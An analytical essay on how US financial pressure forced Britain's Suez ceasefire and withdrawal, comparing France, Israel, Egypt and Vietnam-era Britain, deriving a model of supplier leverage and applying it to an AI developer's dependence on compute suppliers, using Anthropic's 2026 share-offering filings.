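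Eden, Macmillan and Lloyd all later denied that the Soviet threat influenced them, and Horne agrees that it was not critical. Lucas is more doubtful, because ministers discussed it at length on 6 November, after Bulganin's letter had reached London at two o'clock that morning. Eden reportedly dismissed the threats as "twaddle", but Britain's ambassador in Moscow advised that it was vital to get back into step with the Americans to deter the Soviet Union. The Iraqi royal family also passed on a report that 80 Soviet bombers had flown to Syria.

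Better information about the Soviet threat came too late to inform the Cabinet's decision. An American intelligence officer told his British colleagues at ten o'clock that the Soviet Union would not act, but the Cabinet had begun its meeting fifteen minutes earlier. At 4.42 in the afternoon, after ministers had decided, the chiefs of staff told the British commander that Soviet intervention was unlikely. The threat may have been empty, but ministers could not know that, and it gave them another reason to want American protection.

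The war divided the British public but didn't destroy the government's majority. A Gallup poll on 1 and 2 November found that 37 per cent of people thought military action was right and 44 per cent thought it was wrong. On 4 November, more than 30,000 protesters gathered in Trafalgar Square, and police closed nearby Downing Street to the public. Two junior ministers resigned. But only eight Conservative members of parliament declined to support the government, so Eden could probably have kept his majority in the Commons through a few more days of war.

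The Commonwealth was divided too. Australia and New Zealand voted with Britain at the UN, while Canada led the effort to create the UN force. On 8 November the Labour opposition proposed an amendment regretting the "division in the Commonwealth" that the government's policy had caused (Hansard, 1956). Opposition within the Commonwealth could also affect the pound, because Commonwealth governments held so much sterling. Eden later blamed part of the selling on Indian and Chinese operations meant to weaken the pound, though he may have been wrong about India, as he was about New York.

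Eden's health probably mattered less to the ceasefire than to the withdrawal. He had been in pain since an operation in 1953, and in early November the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, thought Eden was close to a breakdown. A healthier prime minister might have questioned Macmillan more closely, but he would still have faced a divided Cabinet and an unfriendly American government.

Lucas weighs these causes and concludes that the American position mattered most. If Washington had supported Britain, he argues, the IMF would have lent it money, American oil would have replaced the supplies it had lost, an American warning would have deterred the Soviet Union, and friendly votes could have delayed the UN resolutions. This is a good argument about American opposition as a whole, but it does not show that financial pressure alone was enough. The United States also could not have restored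 the excuse for the landings once Israel had finished fighting.

Eden did tell Mollet that day that Britain could not withstand American pressure on the pound. This is better evidence than most of the memoirs, though Eden had a reason to give an ally an excuse that sounded beyond his control. Ministers most likely stopped because they feared several consequences of carrying on without the United States, including running out of dollars.

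### Why the troops left

After the ceasefire, some ministers still hoped to gain something from the invasion by keeping troops in the canal area until the UN force arrived and using them to bargain over who would clear and run the canal. Most of the reasons for haste on 6 November had faded by the middle of the month. The fighting was over, British aircraft had found no Soviet build-up in Syria, and the government had kept its majority, but the financial problem was getting worse.

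On 12 November, Treasury and Bank of England officials concluded that Britain could not keep losing reserves without devaluing, and could not get the help it needed without a "friendly and compliant attitude" from the United States. Around the same time, the Egypt Committee agreed in principle to a phased withdrawal, but Eden insisted on linking it to the clearance of the canal.

Eden's illness removed that obstacle. On 18 November his doctor told Macmillan that the prime minister must take a holiday. The doctor did not say that Eden would resign, but Macmillan told the American ambassador, Aldrich, that Eden's absence would lead to his retirement, and that the new leadership would move towards withdrawal if the Americans provided "a fig leaf to cover our nakedness". Eisenhower was pleased, and told Aldrich to promise plenty of fig leaves once the troops began to leave.

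Eden flew to Jamaica on 23 November without knowing about these conversations. A week later he wrote to his private secretary that Britain should stand firm. He admitted the finances could become difficult but thought the country had resources. Butler and his colleagues kept him at a distance and told him he should not interrupt his rest. Eden replied that he would "pipe down". If he had stayed in London, he might have delayed the decision, but he would have had to explain where the dollars would come from.

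The Cabinet's discussions show the financial motive plainly. On 20 November Macmillan warned that ministers might soon have to choose between using all of Britain's financial resources to hold the pound's exchange rate and letting it fall. They could therefore have stayed in Egypt if they had been willing to let the pound fall. Boughton, writing for the IMF (2001), explains that they were reluctant because a cheaper pound would have made oil more expensive and might have destroyed the sterling area and the pound's role as a reserve currency.

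Lloyd had other reasons for withdrawing. On 28 November he told the Cabinet that a rapid withdrawal would win back American sympathy, improve Britain's chances of economic help, and remove obstacles to clearing the canal. Some ministers wanted to "dig in". They worried about a revolt by Conservative MPs, and pointed to signs that Egypt was weakening and that British opinion was moving their way. The next day Macmillan gave the Cabinet the November losses. On 30 November ministers agreed that Lloyd should announce the withdrawal, although some of them thought the UN's assurances were inadequate.

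The Cabinet minutes of 1 December, in CVCE's copy, connect the money and the withdrawal of troops most clearly. Macmillan expected Britain to lose at least another $300 million in December, and he saw no prospect of a fundamental improvement without normal political relations with the United States and money from the IMF. At the same meeting, ministers discussed Lloyd's withdrawal statement. They wanted it to avoid overemphasising Britain's dependence on Middle Eastern oil and to end by announcing that the operation had achieved its original aims, so the statement is not a reliable guide to the government's real motives.

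### Did Suez cause Britain's decline or reveal it?

Many people have treated the withdrawal as the moment when Britain stopped being a great power. Bogdanor (2015), in *The Suez Crisis, 1956*, calls Eden the last prime minister to act as if Britain were still a world power. *Sir Anthony Eden and John Foster Dulles*, an essay in The New York Review of Books, accepts that the retreat did not itself cause the collapse of the British and French empires in Africa, but calls it an "imperial death knell" that drove Macmillan and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, to give up what they had promised to defend. Within four years, Macmillan gave his "wind of change" speech about African independence.

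Peden (2012), in *Suez and Britain's Decline as a World Power*, argues that Suez "merely confirmed" that Britain depended on the United States. He agrees that Eden's misjudgement ended his career and damaged Britain's reputation. But Eden had acted against the accepted wisdom among British officials that Britain needed American support. The quarrel had no lasting effect on Anglo-American relations. Britain's relationship with its empire was changing before 1956, and its later turn towards Europe owed little to the crisis.

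Peden's best evidence comes from the government's reviews of its own policy before and after Suez. The departments responsible for foreign and colonial policy were slow to change their minds after the crisis, which would be surprising if it had shocked Britain into accepting a smaller role. They began to shift from 1959, because the Treasury argued that high defence spending was hurting the economy and because Britain's population was growing slowly compared with those of its larger rivals. By 1970 Britain had about 56 million people, while the United States had 203 million and the Soviet Union 242 million.

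Macmillan had said something similar at the time. In the Cabinet Secretary's notes of a meeting on 8 January 1957, in The National Archives' *Cabinet Minutes* (1957), he told his colleagues that Suez had revealed the situation rather than changed it, then listed Britain's debts and the cost of defence and social services. This view was also convenient for Macmillan, who had pressed for the invasion and was about to become prime minister, because it put the blame on problems older than his own mistakes.

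The historian Gerold Krozewski argued that Suez revealed how fragile Britain's economy was without American support. Peden replies that the Treasury already knew this. But the Cabinet had not fully taken it in. Bridges had told Macmillan, the Chancellor, that American support was essential, yet Macmillan kept backing the invasion. Ministers who had heard too little of the Treasury's warnings learned of this weakness only when Britain lost reserves in November 1956.

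## Why did pressure work faster on Britain than on France, Israel or Egypt?

Britain gave way to financial pressure within weeks, although it did not have the weakest economy of the countries that fought at Suez. It had a current account surplus, while France was running a large deficit and paying for a war in Algeria. Israel relied partly on gifts from abroad, and Egypt could no longer use the money it held in Britain and the United States. France left Egypt when Britain did, but largely because it could not stay alone. Israel held out until March 1957 and got something in return for leaving, and Egypt kept the canal.

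All four countries borrowed from the IMF, for a total of $858 million in nine months, according to Boughton. The IMF's *Annual Report 1957* and the following year's report list about $561 million for Britain, $262.5 million for France, $30 million for Egypt and $3.75 million for Israel. Only Britain was borrowing to survive a speculative attack. The other three currencies were not convertible, so people who lost faith in them could not easily exchange them for dollars, and speculation mattered little.

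Pressure worked faster on Britain because the United States could hurt Britain just by refusing to help. Hurting France, Israel or Egypt as quickly would have required the United States to inflict the losses itself.

### France borrowed before it fought

France asked the IMF for a stand-by arrangement on 11 October 1956. The IMF approved it on 17 October, three days after General Challe brought his war plan to Eden and a week before the agreement at Sèvres. The arrangement allowed France to draw $262.5 million, which was half of its quota according to a United Nations meeting record.

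France had enough economic reason to ask the IMF for money, though it could also have seen the advantage of having it before November. The timing raises the suspicion that Paris was preparing for a quarrel with Washington, but the best evidence against this comes from the IMF's internal papers, which Breuss-Burgess used in *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You*. The IMF's staff worried about the franc's exchange rate and the size of the request. They blamed France's losses on heavy imports during an economic boom, a bad harvest and the Algerian war, and their reports did not mention Suez.

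A stand-by arrangement leaves the lender less discretion. To deny France the money in November, the United States would have had to persuade the IMF's board to break a promise. The credit served as insurance and did not pay for the war, since France did not draw on it until February 1957, after its troops had left Egypt.

Britain arranged no such stand-by that month. One equal to half of its quota, which was much larger than France's, would have provided $650 million, more than twice what Britain's reserves lost in November. France could request a stand-by with less risk of alarming the markets because it was harder to move money out of francs.

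France also had less to lose from a devaluation. When Cameron Cobbold, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Macmillan about the pound on 17 October, Commonwealth central bankers had already warned him that another devaluation "would mean the end of the sterling area". The pound financed about half of the world's trade, by the estimate Breuss-Burgess cites. France had its own currency zone in its colonies, but the franc did not have that role in world trade. France had devalued several times since the war, and did so again in 1957 and 1958.

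This doesn't show that France could have defied the United States for long, since it also needed Middle Eastern oil. *Down But Not Out* (Brock, 2012), an undergraduate thesis on Britain after Suez, cites Eisenhower's recollection that Britain had about six weeks' supply and that other western European countries had smaller stocks. France was also fighting under a British commander, General Charles Keightley, and relied on British bases in Cyprus and Malta. It therefore had to stop when Britain did, and its ability to withstand American pressure alone was never tested.

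The United States had a stronger financial hold on France in January 1958 than during the Suez crisis, because France needed credit from the IMF, the European Payments Union and the American government all at once. According to Time's *France Corner of Blue*, the negotiators carefully avoided mentioning the quickest way to fix France's finances, which was to end the Algerian war. The war cost $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year, which was roughly the whole budget deficit that the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, was promising not to exceed. Yet the United States did not openly use its financial hold to make France leave Algeria.

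### Israel bargained for its withdrawal

Israel faced a clear demand to withdraw, and on 8 November David Ben-Gurion assured Eisenhower that Israeli forces would leave once a UN force was ready to move into the canal area. By mid-January they had left most of Sinai, but they stayed in the Gaza Strip, from which raiders had attacked Israel, and at the mouth of the Gulf of Aqaba, where Egypt had been blocking ships bound for Israel's southern port.

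Pressure on Israel built slowly. On 24 January Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Washington that it would struggle to defeat a proposal for sanctions on Israel, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Israeli Discussions Concerning the Disposition of Gaza*. In February a Jordanian diplomat told Lodge that Arab and Asian countries had 18 sponsors for such a resolution, according to Wilcox's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs* to Dulles.

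Eisenhower wanted a resolution asking every UN member to suspend private as well as official help to Israel. According to *Eisenhower Reveals His 1957 Aims to Penalize Israel on Sinai Issue*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report on his memoirs, his Treasury estimated that Americans gave Israel about $40 million a year and bought another $50 million to $60 million of its bonds. Losing up to $100 million a year would have been a serious blow to a small country that imported far more than it exported.

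But this would have hurt Israel slowly, because it would have lost the money over months and had other sources of support. West Germany was paying it reparations under a 1952 agreement, and France was its main arms supplier. Eisenhower also could not get his way simply by doing nothing, as he had with Britain. He had to win a vote at the UN and then interfere with gifts from American citizens.

Congress made it politically difficult for Eisenhower to impose sanctions on Israel. Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democratic majority in the Senate, and William Knowland, the Republican leader there, objected that he was applying one standard to the weak and another to the strong, since he had done little to punish the Soviet Union for crushing the revolt in Hungary. Johnson told him that the Senate would not approve sanctions. Eisenhower also needed the Senate's votes that winter for his programme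 of aid to the Middle East. Selwyn Lloyd told the British Cabinet on 11 February that officials in Washington increasingly thought sanctions would set a dangerous precedent, according to the minutes in Jewish Virtual Library's *British Seek to Avoid Israel Sanctions For Suez War* (1957).

Dulles, however, warned that if the United States made withdrawal any easier for Israel, Arab countries would conclude that Jewish influence controlled American policy and would turn to the Soviet Union. *Eisenhower Ends Georgia Rest To Study Israel Sanctions Move*, an Associated Press report in The Harvard Crimson, described the president as caught in a "political squeeze". He met 28 congressional leaders on 20 February. That evening, in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1957), Eisenhower asked whether a country that had attacked another should be able to "impose conditions on its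 own withdrawal". He thought not, and said that the UN had no choice but to put pressure on Israel.

Israel did impose conditions, however, and had some success. Ben-Gurion wanted to keep control of Gaza's civil administration and police and to secure free passage for ships to the Gulf of Aqaba. He failed to keep Gaza, but Dulles had already stated on 11 February that the gulf was an international waterway and that the United States was ready to use it and to support others who did. UN troops were to stand at its mouth. In late February the Israeli ambassador discussed a formula for withdrawal with Christian Pineau, the French foreign minister, and the next day Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, discussed it with Dulles. Meir announced the withdrawal on 1 March, and the last troops left on 12 March.

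Breuss-Burgess gives much of the credit to Hammarskjöld's negotiations over the gulf. The threat of sanctions and the promise of passage came so close together that nobody can say which influenced Israel more, and each probably made the other more effective. The promise held until May 1967, when Nasser expelled the UN force and closed the gulf to Israeli ships again. Israel went to war the next month.

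The IMF did not join in the pressure on Israel. Its board took Israel's request for a larger quota off the agenda after the invasion, but on 27 February, while Israeli troops were still in Egypt, it agreed to raise the quota from $4.5 million to $7.5 million. Breuss-Burgess takes this as evidence against Kunz's view that the IMF was simply an American instrument. The sum is too small to prove much, because Washington had little reason to oppose an extra $3 million. The British loan does not settle the dispute either, because Britain's formal request reached the board only after Humphrey had agreed to it, so the board never had to choose between its own judgement and American wishes.

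### Egypt could manage without the frozen money

Britain and the United States had tried financial pressure on Egypt three months before Britain came under similar pressure. According to CVCE's *The Suez Crisis*, British, French and American officials met in London a few days after Nasser took over the canal company and discussed freezing Egyptian assets. Britain blocked Egypt's sterling accounts, and the United States froze Egyptian government funds.

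The freeze kept Egypt from using some of its money, but it did not make the Egyptian currency depend on the confidence of foreign holders. Egypt had left the sterling area in 1947 and had spent years trying to build a currency that did not depend on London. It had begun buying Soviet arms through Czechoslovakia, so it had another powerful supplier. The canal also earned foreign currency, at least until the fighting closed it. Western governments were asking Nasser to give up canal revenue to recover some of Egypt's frozen funds.

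The IMF helped Egypt too. On 21 September Egypt asked to draw its gold tranche, the part of a member's quota that corresponds to the gold it has paid in. The IMF almost never refused such requests, and it approved this one the next day. Its managers agreed to tell the press, if asked, that the transaction was routine. Egypt applied again in January 1957, and the board approved the request on 4 February. Breuss-Burgess reports that the reasons for Egypt's difficulties included British and American sanctions and the loss of canal tolls. The IMF was therefore lending to Egypt partly to offset sanctions imposed by its own two largest members.

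American leaders had mixed feelings about what they wanted from Egypt. Eisenhower believed that Egypt was within its rights to nationalise a company on its own territory, and cared mainly that the canal should stay open to everyone. This gave the United States a weak basis for demanding the canal back. Giving it up, however, would have publicly humiliated Nasser and perhaps ended his rule. The freeze on Egyptian funds may have been more useful for the smaller purpose of getting compensation for the company's shareholders. Egypt agreed to compensate them in 1958, and the governments began to release the funds.

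### Why some dependence gives power and some does not

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany had gained influence over its smaller neighbours. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Germany could have done so without much trouble. Hirschman argued that this influence depends on how much the weaker country gains from the trade and how hard that trade would be to replace.

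In *Power and Interdependence*, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (1977) distinguished sensitivity, the immediate harm from a cut-off, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after a country has adapted. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Britain was very sensitive in November 1956. With a year to adapt, it could have let the pound fall, rationed imports and sold its American securities, but it had only weeks before it had to publish its reserves.

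Jonathan Kirshner's *Currency and Coercion* (1995) uses Suez as a major case. A government can damage another country's currency by selling it. If others are already selling, the government can do as much harm by declining to help, and it can deny that it is attacking anyone. In 1956 the American government declined to help Britain while others were selling sterling.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar ideas to companies, hospitals and other organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation depends on another party when that party can decide who gets an important resource and there are few alternatives. They also thought an organisation was more likely to comply with a demand if whoever made it could see whether the organisation had complied, and less likely if complying would anger someone else it needed. The risk of angering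 someone else helps to explain Eisenhower's trouble with Congress as well as the behaviour of those he was pressing.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks rather than pairs of countries. Payments, data and supplies often pass through a few central hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut someone out, as when the SWIFT payment-messaging network cut off Iranian banks in 2012. London was such a hub for users of sterling, so Britain could freeze Egypt's accounts in July 1956. But that role also left Britain owing pounds to many people who could sell them, and by November it needed dollars, whose supply the United States controlled.

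Taken together with the four cases, this work suggests five conditions under which a supplier has leverage:

1. Few suppliers control something vital to the target.
2. The target cannot find a substitute in time.
3. Withholding costs the supplier less than it expects to gain.
4. The demand is clear, and the supplier can see whether the target has complied.
5. The target values the supply more than the action it would have to give up.

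### Two inequalities

The conditions describe two decisions. The supplier has to be willing to withhold, and the target has to prefer giving in. Let *b* be the benefit to the supplier if the target gives in, *p* the probability that withholding will make it do so, and *c* the cost to the supplier of withholding. The threat is credible if:

*p* × *b* > *c*

For the target, let *V* be the value of the action it would have to give up, minus anything the supplier offers in return. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer without the supply, and *s* the share of that loss it could avoid by using substitutes or its own stocks, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Finally, let *r* be the probability of losing the supply if it refuses the demand, and *a* the probability of losing it even if it complies. The target yields if:

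(*r* − *a*) × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *V*

The first two conditions keep *s* low. A target can avoid most of the loss if there are many suppliers or if it has time to find a new one. The third condition is the first inequality. It also affects the second, because a target will put *r* close to zero if it sees that the supplier would lose too much by withholding. A clear demand and visible compliance keep *a* low. If Britain had expected to be refused dollars even after leaving Egypt, it would have gained nothing by leaving. The fifth condition is the second inequality as a whole.

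Suppose a target values its action at 10 and would lose 40 without the supply, but its preparations would let it avoid half of that loss. It puts the chance of a cut-off at 80 per cent if it refuses the demand and 10 per cent if it complies. Refusing therefore adds an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.5 × 40, or 14, which is more than the action is worth, so it yields. If better preparations let it avoid three-quarters of the loss, the added expected loss would fall to 7 and it would refuse, even with the same supplier, demand and aims.

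Britain's *L* grew during November as its reserves fell, while its *V* shrank because the troops were achieving less and less by staying. American assurances about the Gulf of Aqaba lowered Israel's *V*, since Israel could now hope to keep its passage through the Gulf after withdrawing its troops. The Soviet Union hardly needed American supplies, and Eisenhower said in his February address that its size, its power and its veto at the UN made it "relatively impervious" to anything but moral pressure. Johnson accurately described a double standard, but the United States had leverage only over countries that needed something from it.

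Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and members of the same government can assign them different values. Eden put a higher *V* on staying in Egypt than Macmillan did by late November, so Eden's departure for Jamaica changed the outcome without changing Britain's finances. The inequalities are useful mainly for showing which facts to look for.

### Vietnam: when Britain needed dollars and still refused

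These conditions were drawn partly from the Suez cases, so their fit with those cases is expected. Britain's refusal to fight in Vietnam is a harder test, because Britain again needed American help for the pound but this time did not do what Washington wanted.

Harold Wilson became prime minister in October 1964, when Britain had a large trade deficit, and his majority in the Commons was only a few seats. Speculators attacked the pound repeatedly over the next three years. IMF lending had first jumped during the Suez Crisis, and it jumped twice more during the sterling crises of the 1960s. The United States also helped to organise credit from other central banks. President Lyndon Johnson wanted Britain to send at least a few soldiers to Vietnam to show that America had allies there.

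Some of Johnson's advisers linked support for the pound to British troops in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote to him in July 1965 that it made no sense to rescue the pound while there was no British flag in Vietnam, and that a British brigade there would be worth a billion dollars to sterling. Yet Johnson's government joined a new rescue of the pound in September, and Wilson never sent a brigade.

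The main difference from 1956 was how much refusing would hurt the United States. Humphrey could risk the pound in 1956 because the dollar was safe. By Johnson's presidency, American gold reserves had fallen from about $22 billion to about $14 billion. Johnson could not take the same risk, because officials in Washington feared that if Britain devalued, speculators would turn on the dollar next. In terms of the first inequality, *c* had risen a great deal, while *b* was small because a British brigade would have made little military difference.

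The demand was also less clear. The American government wanted Britain to avoid devaluation, control spending at home and keep its forces in Germany and east of Suez, including Malaysia, Singapore and the Persian Gulf. Britain mostly did so for the time being, though historians disagree about whether the two governments made an explicit bargain. Washington could also have made its help conditional on British troops in Vietnam, but it would have risked losing these other commitments. Wilson could hardly send soldiers to an unpopular war in exchange for a loan when a few rebels in his own party could bring him down. He supported American policy in public instead, with some reservations about the bombing.

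So the United States still had leverage, but used it for something it wanted more. Even then, its leverage had limits. Britain devalued the pound to $2.40 in November 1967, and two months later announced that it would withdraw most of its forces from east of Suez by the end of 1971.

The table rates each case on the five conditions. A question mark means that the evidence is thin.

| Case | Few suppliers | No substitute in time | Cheap enough to withhold | Clear demand | Supply worth more than the action | Result |
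|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 1956 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the ceasefire | Yes, by the end of the month | Left by 22 December |
| France, November 1956 | Partly | No for credit, yes for oil | Yes? | Yes | Unclear? | Left with Britain |
| Israel, 1956–57 | Partly | Partly? | Barely | Yes | Only with assurances? | Left in March 1957 |
| Egypt, from July 1956 | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Kept the canal |
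| Britain and Vietnam, 1965–67 | Yes | Yes? | No | No | No? | Sent no brigade |

Britain in late November is the only case that meets all five conditions and the only one in which withholding worked quickly. This gives the theory some support, but there are only five cases, and the people who rated them knew how each one ended. France is the least informative case because Britain's decision settled the matter first. The Vietnam case also depends on what Wilson would have done if Johnson had threatened to let the pound fall, which Johnson never did.

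### How Britain and France responded

Britain and France both learned that the United States could help to stop them, but they tried to avoid a repeat in different ways. Britain tried not to quarrel with Washington again. Brock argues that the United States began the reconciliation because it and Britain both wanted to protect Middle Eastern oil and contain the Soviet Union, and could do so better together. In 1958 the two countries signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons information.

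Closer cooperation left Britain more dependent on American supplies. In 1960 it cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy an American one called Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because of its cost and failed tests, which left Britain with ageing bombers and no new weapon for them. Macmillan had to ask President John F. Kennedy for submarine-launched Polaris missiles instead when they met at Nassau that December, and he got them on good terms. Britain agreed to assign its missiles to NATO but kept the right to use them alone if its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

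France wanted to depend less on the United States. It had started work towards an atomic bomb before Suez, but the crisis strengthened the argument that France could not count on an ally to protect interests the ally did not share. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960. Charles de Gaulle, who had returned to power in 1958, put the country's finances in order with a devaluation and budget cuts. By 1965 France was exchanging its dollars for American gold, adding to the losses that made Johnson so worried about the pound. The next year de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command.

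This independence was expensive and incomplete. The first French nuclear bombers, the Mirage IVs, relied on American-built tanker aircraft to refuel on long flights. France's weapons designers also wanted the most powerful American computer, the Control Data 6600, to help develop a hydrogen bomb. The American government blocked the sale in the mid-1960s, and in 1966 France began paying to build up its own computer industry.

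## What do AI developers depend on, and how quickly could they replace it?

In November 1956 only the United States could release enough dollars to save the pound, and Britain had no time to look elsewhere. For an AI developer, the vital supply is compute. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer can rent compute from a fair number of companies, but few companies design the chips, and one company manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Other suppliers, where they exist, may have no spare capacity for months.

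### From the chip factory to the model

Most AI chips come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at about 70 per cent in 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. TSMC buys the machines that print the finest circuits from a single Dutch company, ASML. The fast memory that sits beside an AI chip comes from only three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

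Most developers use graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, the best-known chip designer. AMD sells a rival line. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. TSMC manufactures all of these chips.

Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 29 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Those shares include ordinary business computing as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide to who can host a large model. Smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda specialise in AI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also began renting out data centres built for xAI's Grok models after buying xAI, his AI company, in February 2026.

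Anthropic uses Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, and has written software that assigns work among them. Forlini reports that this took years of investment. If Anthropic has a dispute with one designer, it can move at least part of its work to another kind of chip, but this would not protect it from trouble at TSMC.

TSMC would still find it hard to pressure Anthropic in particular, because it sells chips to Nvidia and Google rather than to Anthropic. It would need those customers to refuse to supply Anthropic, whereas a cloud provider can close Anthropic's account itself.

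Losing access to new chips would also do slower damage than losing a cloud provider. A developer that cannot get new chips can keep using the ones it has, so it would fall behind its competitors gradually. If its cloud provider shuts it out, it immediately loses compute it was using. Cloud providers therefore seem more able to apply the sort of quick pressure that worked on Britain, even though developers have more of them to choose from than chip suppliers.

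### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic owns very little of the infrastructure it runs on. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

These figures became public because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, which it amended several times in November. Press totals for what it owes differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, at least $475 billion with smaller cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips. The first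 amendment, on 2 November, put all purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, including those signed after September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that nearly all of this was for compute and infrastructure. The same amendment raised the Google commitment from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

The table gives five of the commitments. The Microsoft figure is Kahn's $389.9 billion minus the October figures for the other three companies. The third column comes from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis that compared each commitment's yearly value with the supplier's revenue.

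| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly value as a share of supplier's revenue | Supplier's other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | About 4% | Investor, customer, competitor |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 63% | Competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 1.5% | Investor, customer, competitor |
| Microsoft | About $44.9 billion | 2.1% | Investor, customer, competitor |
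| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | 39% | – |

No cloud provider dominates this list, but chip design is more concentrated, as Anthropic had contracts with more companies than it had chip designs. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) breaks down the draft prospectus and lists $111 billion for Google's cloud and more than $160 billion for TPUs obtained through Broadcom. On those figures, which Anthropic has since revised, Google hosted the computing or designed the chips for at least $271 billion of a possible $750 billion, or more than a third.

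Much of the money is committed under take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts make it harder to change suppliers, because if Anthropic fell out with a host and moved its work elsewhere, it could end up paying for both. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice.

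Some of the capacity may never arrive. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 per cent, is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that only $4.3 billion of this was due in the year to September 2027. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its site. AMD's commitment depends partly on agreeing prices and financing.

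Anthropic therefore has fewer independent alternatives than its list of suppliers suggests. If lenders stopped financing data centres, several of the smaller companies could fail to deliver at the same time. Musk said in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies with little revenue apart from AI data centres. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was talking about SpaceX's competitors. But Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk serious enough to add a warning about it in November.

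Anthropic has no trouble raising money. On 17 November it expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and it sold them for $83. The offering closed on 20 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from it before expenses, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale to business partners. That would pay SpaceX's full monthly charge for more than three years. Anthropic also has many more sources of money than it had as a private company. But even with this money, it can't use a data centre in April that nobody has started building.

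### Landlords with a stake in the tenant

The buyers in that private sale came from nearly every stage of the supply chain. They were TSMC's investment arm, the memory maker Micron, the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and the cloud providers Google and Microsoft. They bought non-voting shares, a class held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

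Amazon did not take part, but it already had a large stake. At the end of September it valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic had committed to spend with Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic limits Amazon to 12 per cent of its shares and Google to 14.99 per cent, again without votes. These limits keep Amazon and Google from outvoting anyone, but don't reduce the power they have as Anthropic's hosts.

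Amazon, Google and Microsoft also pay to use Anthropic's models and sell them to businesses through their clouds. If its relationship with one of them ended, Anthropic could lose sales as well as compute.

All three also develop AI products that compete with Anthropic's. In the prospectus, which Forlini quotes, Anthropic warned that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn enough about its business and compute plans to help them compete with it. The first warning matters most for finding a substitute, because if one supplier withdrew during a shortage, Anthropic would have to ask for more compute from companies that were short of it themselves and might prefer to use it to train their own models.

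### Ninety days' notice

SpaceX could leave sooner than any other supplier. Musk described the original arrangement in May 2026 as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX's share filing, quoted by Willison (2026), lists a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since made their deal larger and somewhat safer for Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) describes the October terms in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The notice period is 90 days, so Anthropic could lose the first block of compute by early April and the second by the end of May. None of the other suppliers Anthropic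 names can leave on 90 days' notice.

How much of its compute would Anthropic lose? It does not publish the figure, but there are two ways to estimate it.

One way to measure a developer's dependence on a supplier is to look at spending. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. It did not name the short-term supplier, but SpaceX reported almost exactly the same amount of revenue from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If that is right, SpaceX received about half of the money. It supplied a smaller share of the compute, because short-term compute costs significantly more than long-term compute, according to Anthropic. SpaceX's share would be about a third if short-term compute cost twice as much, and about a quarter if it cost three times as much.

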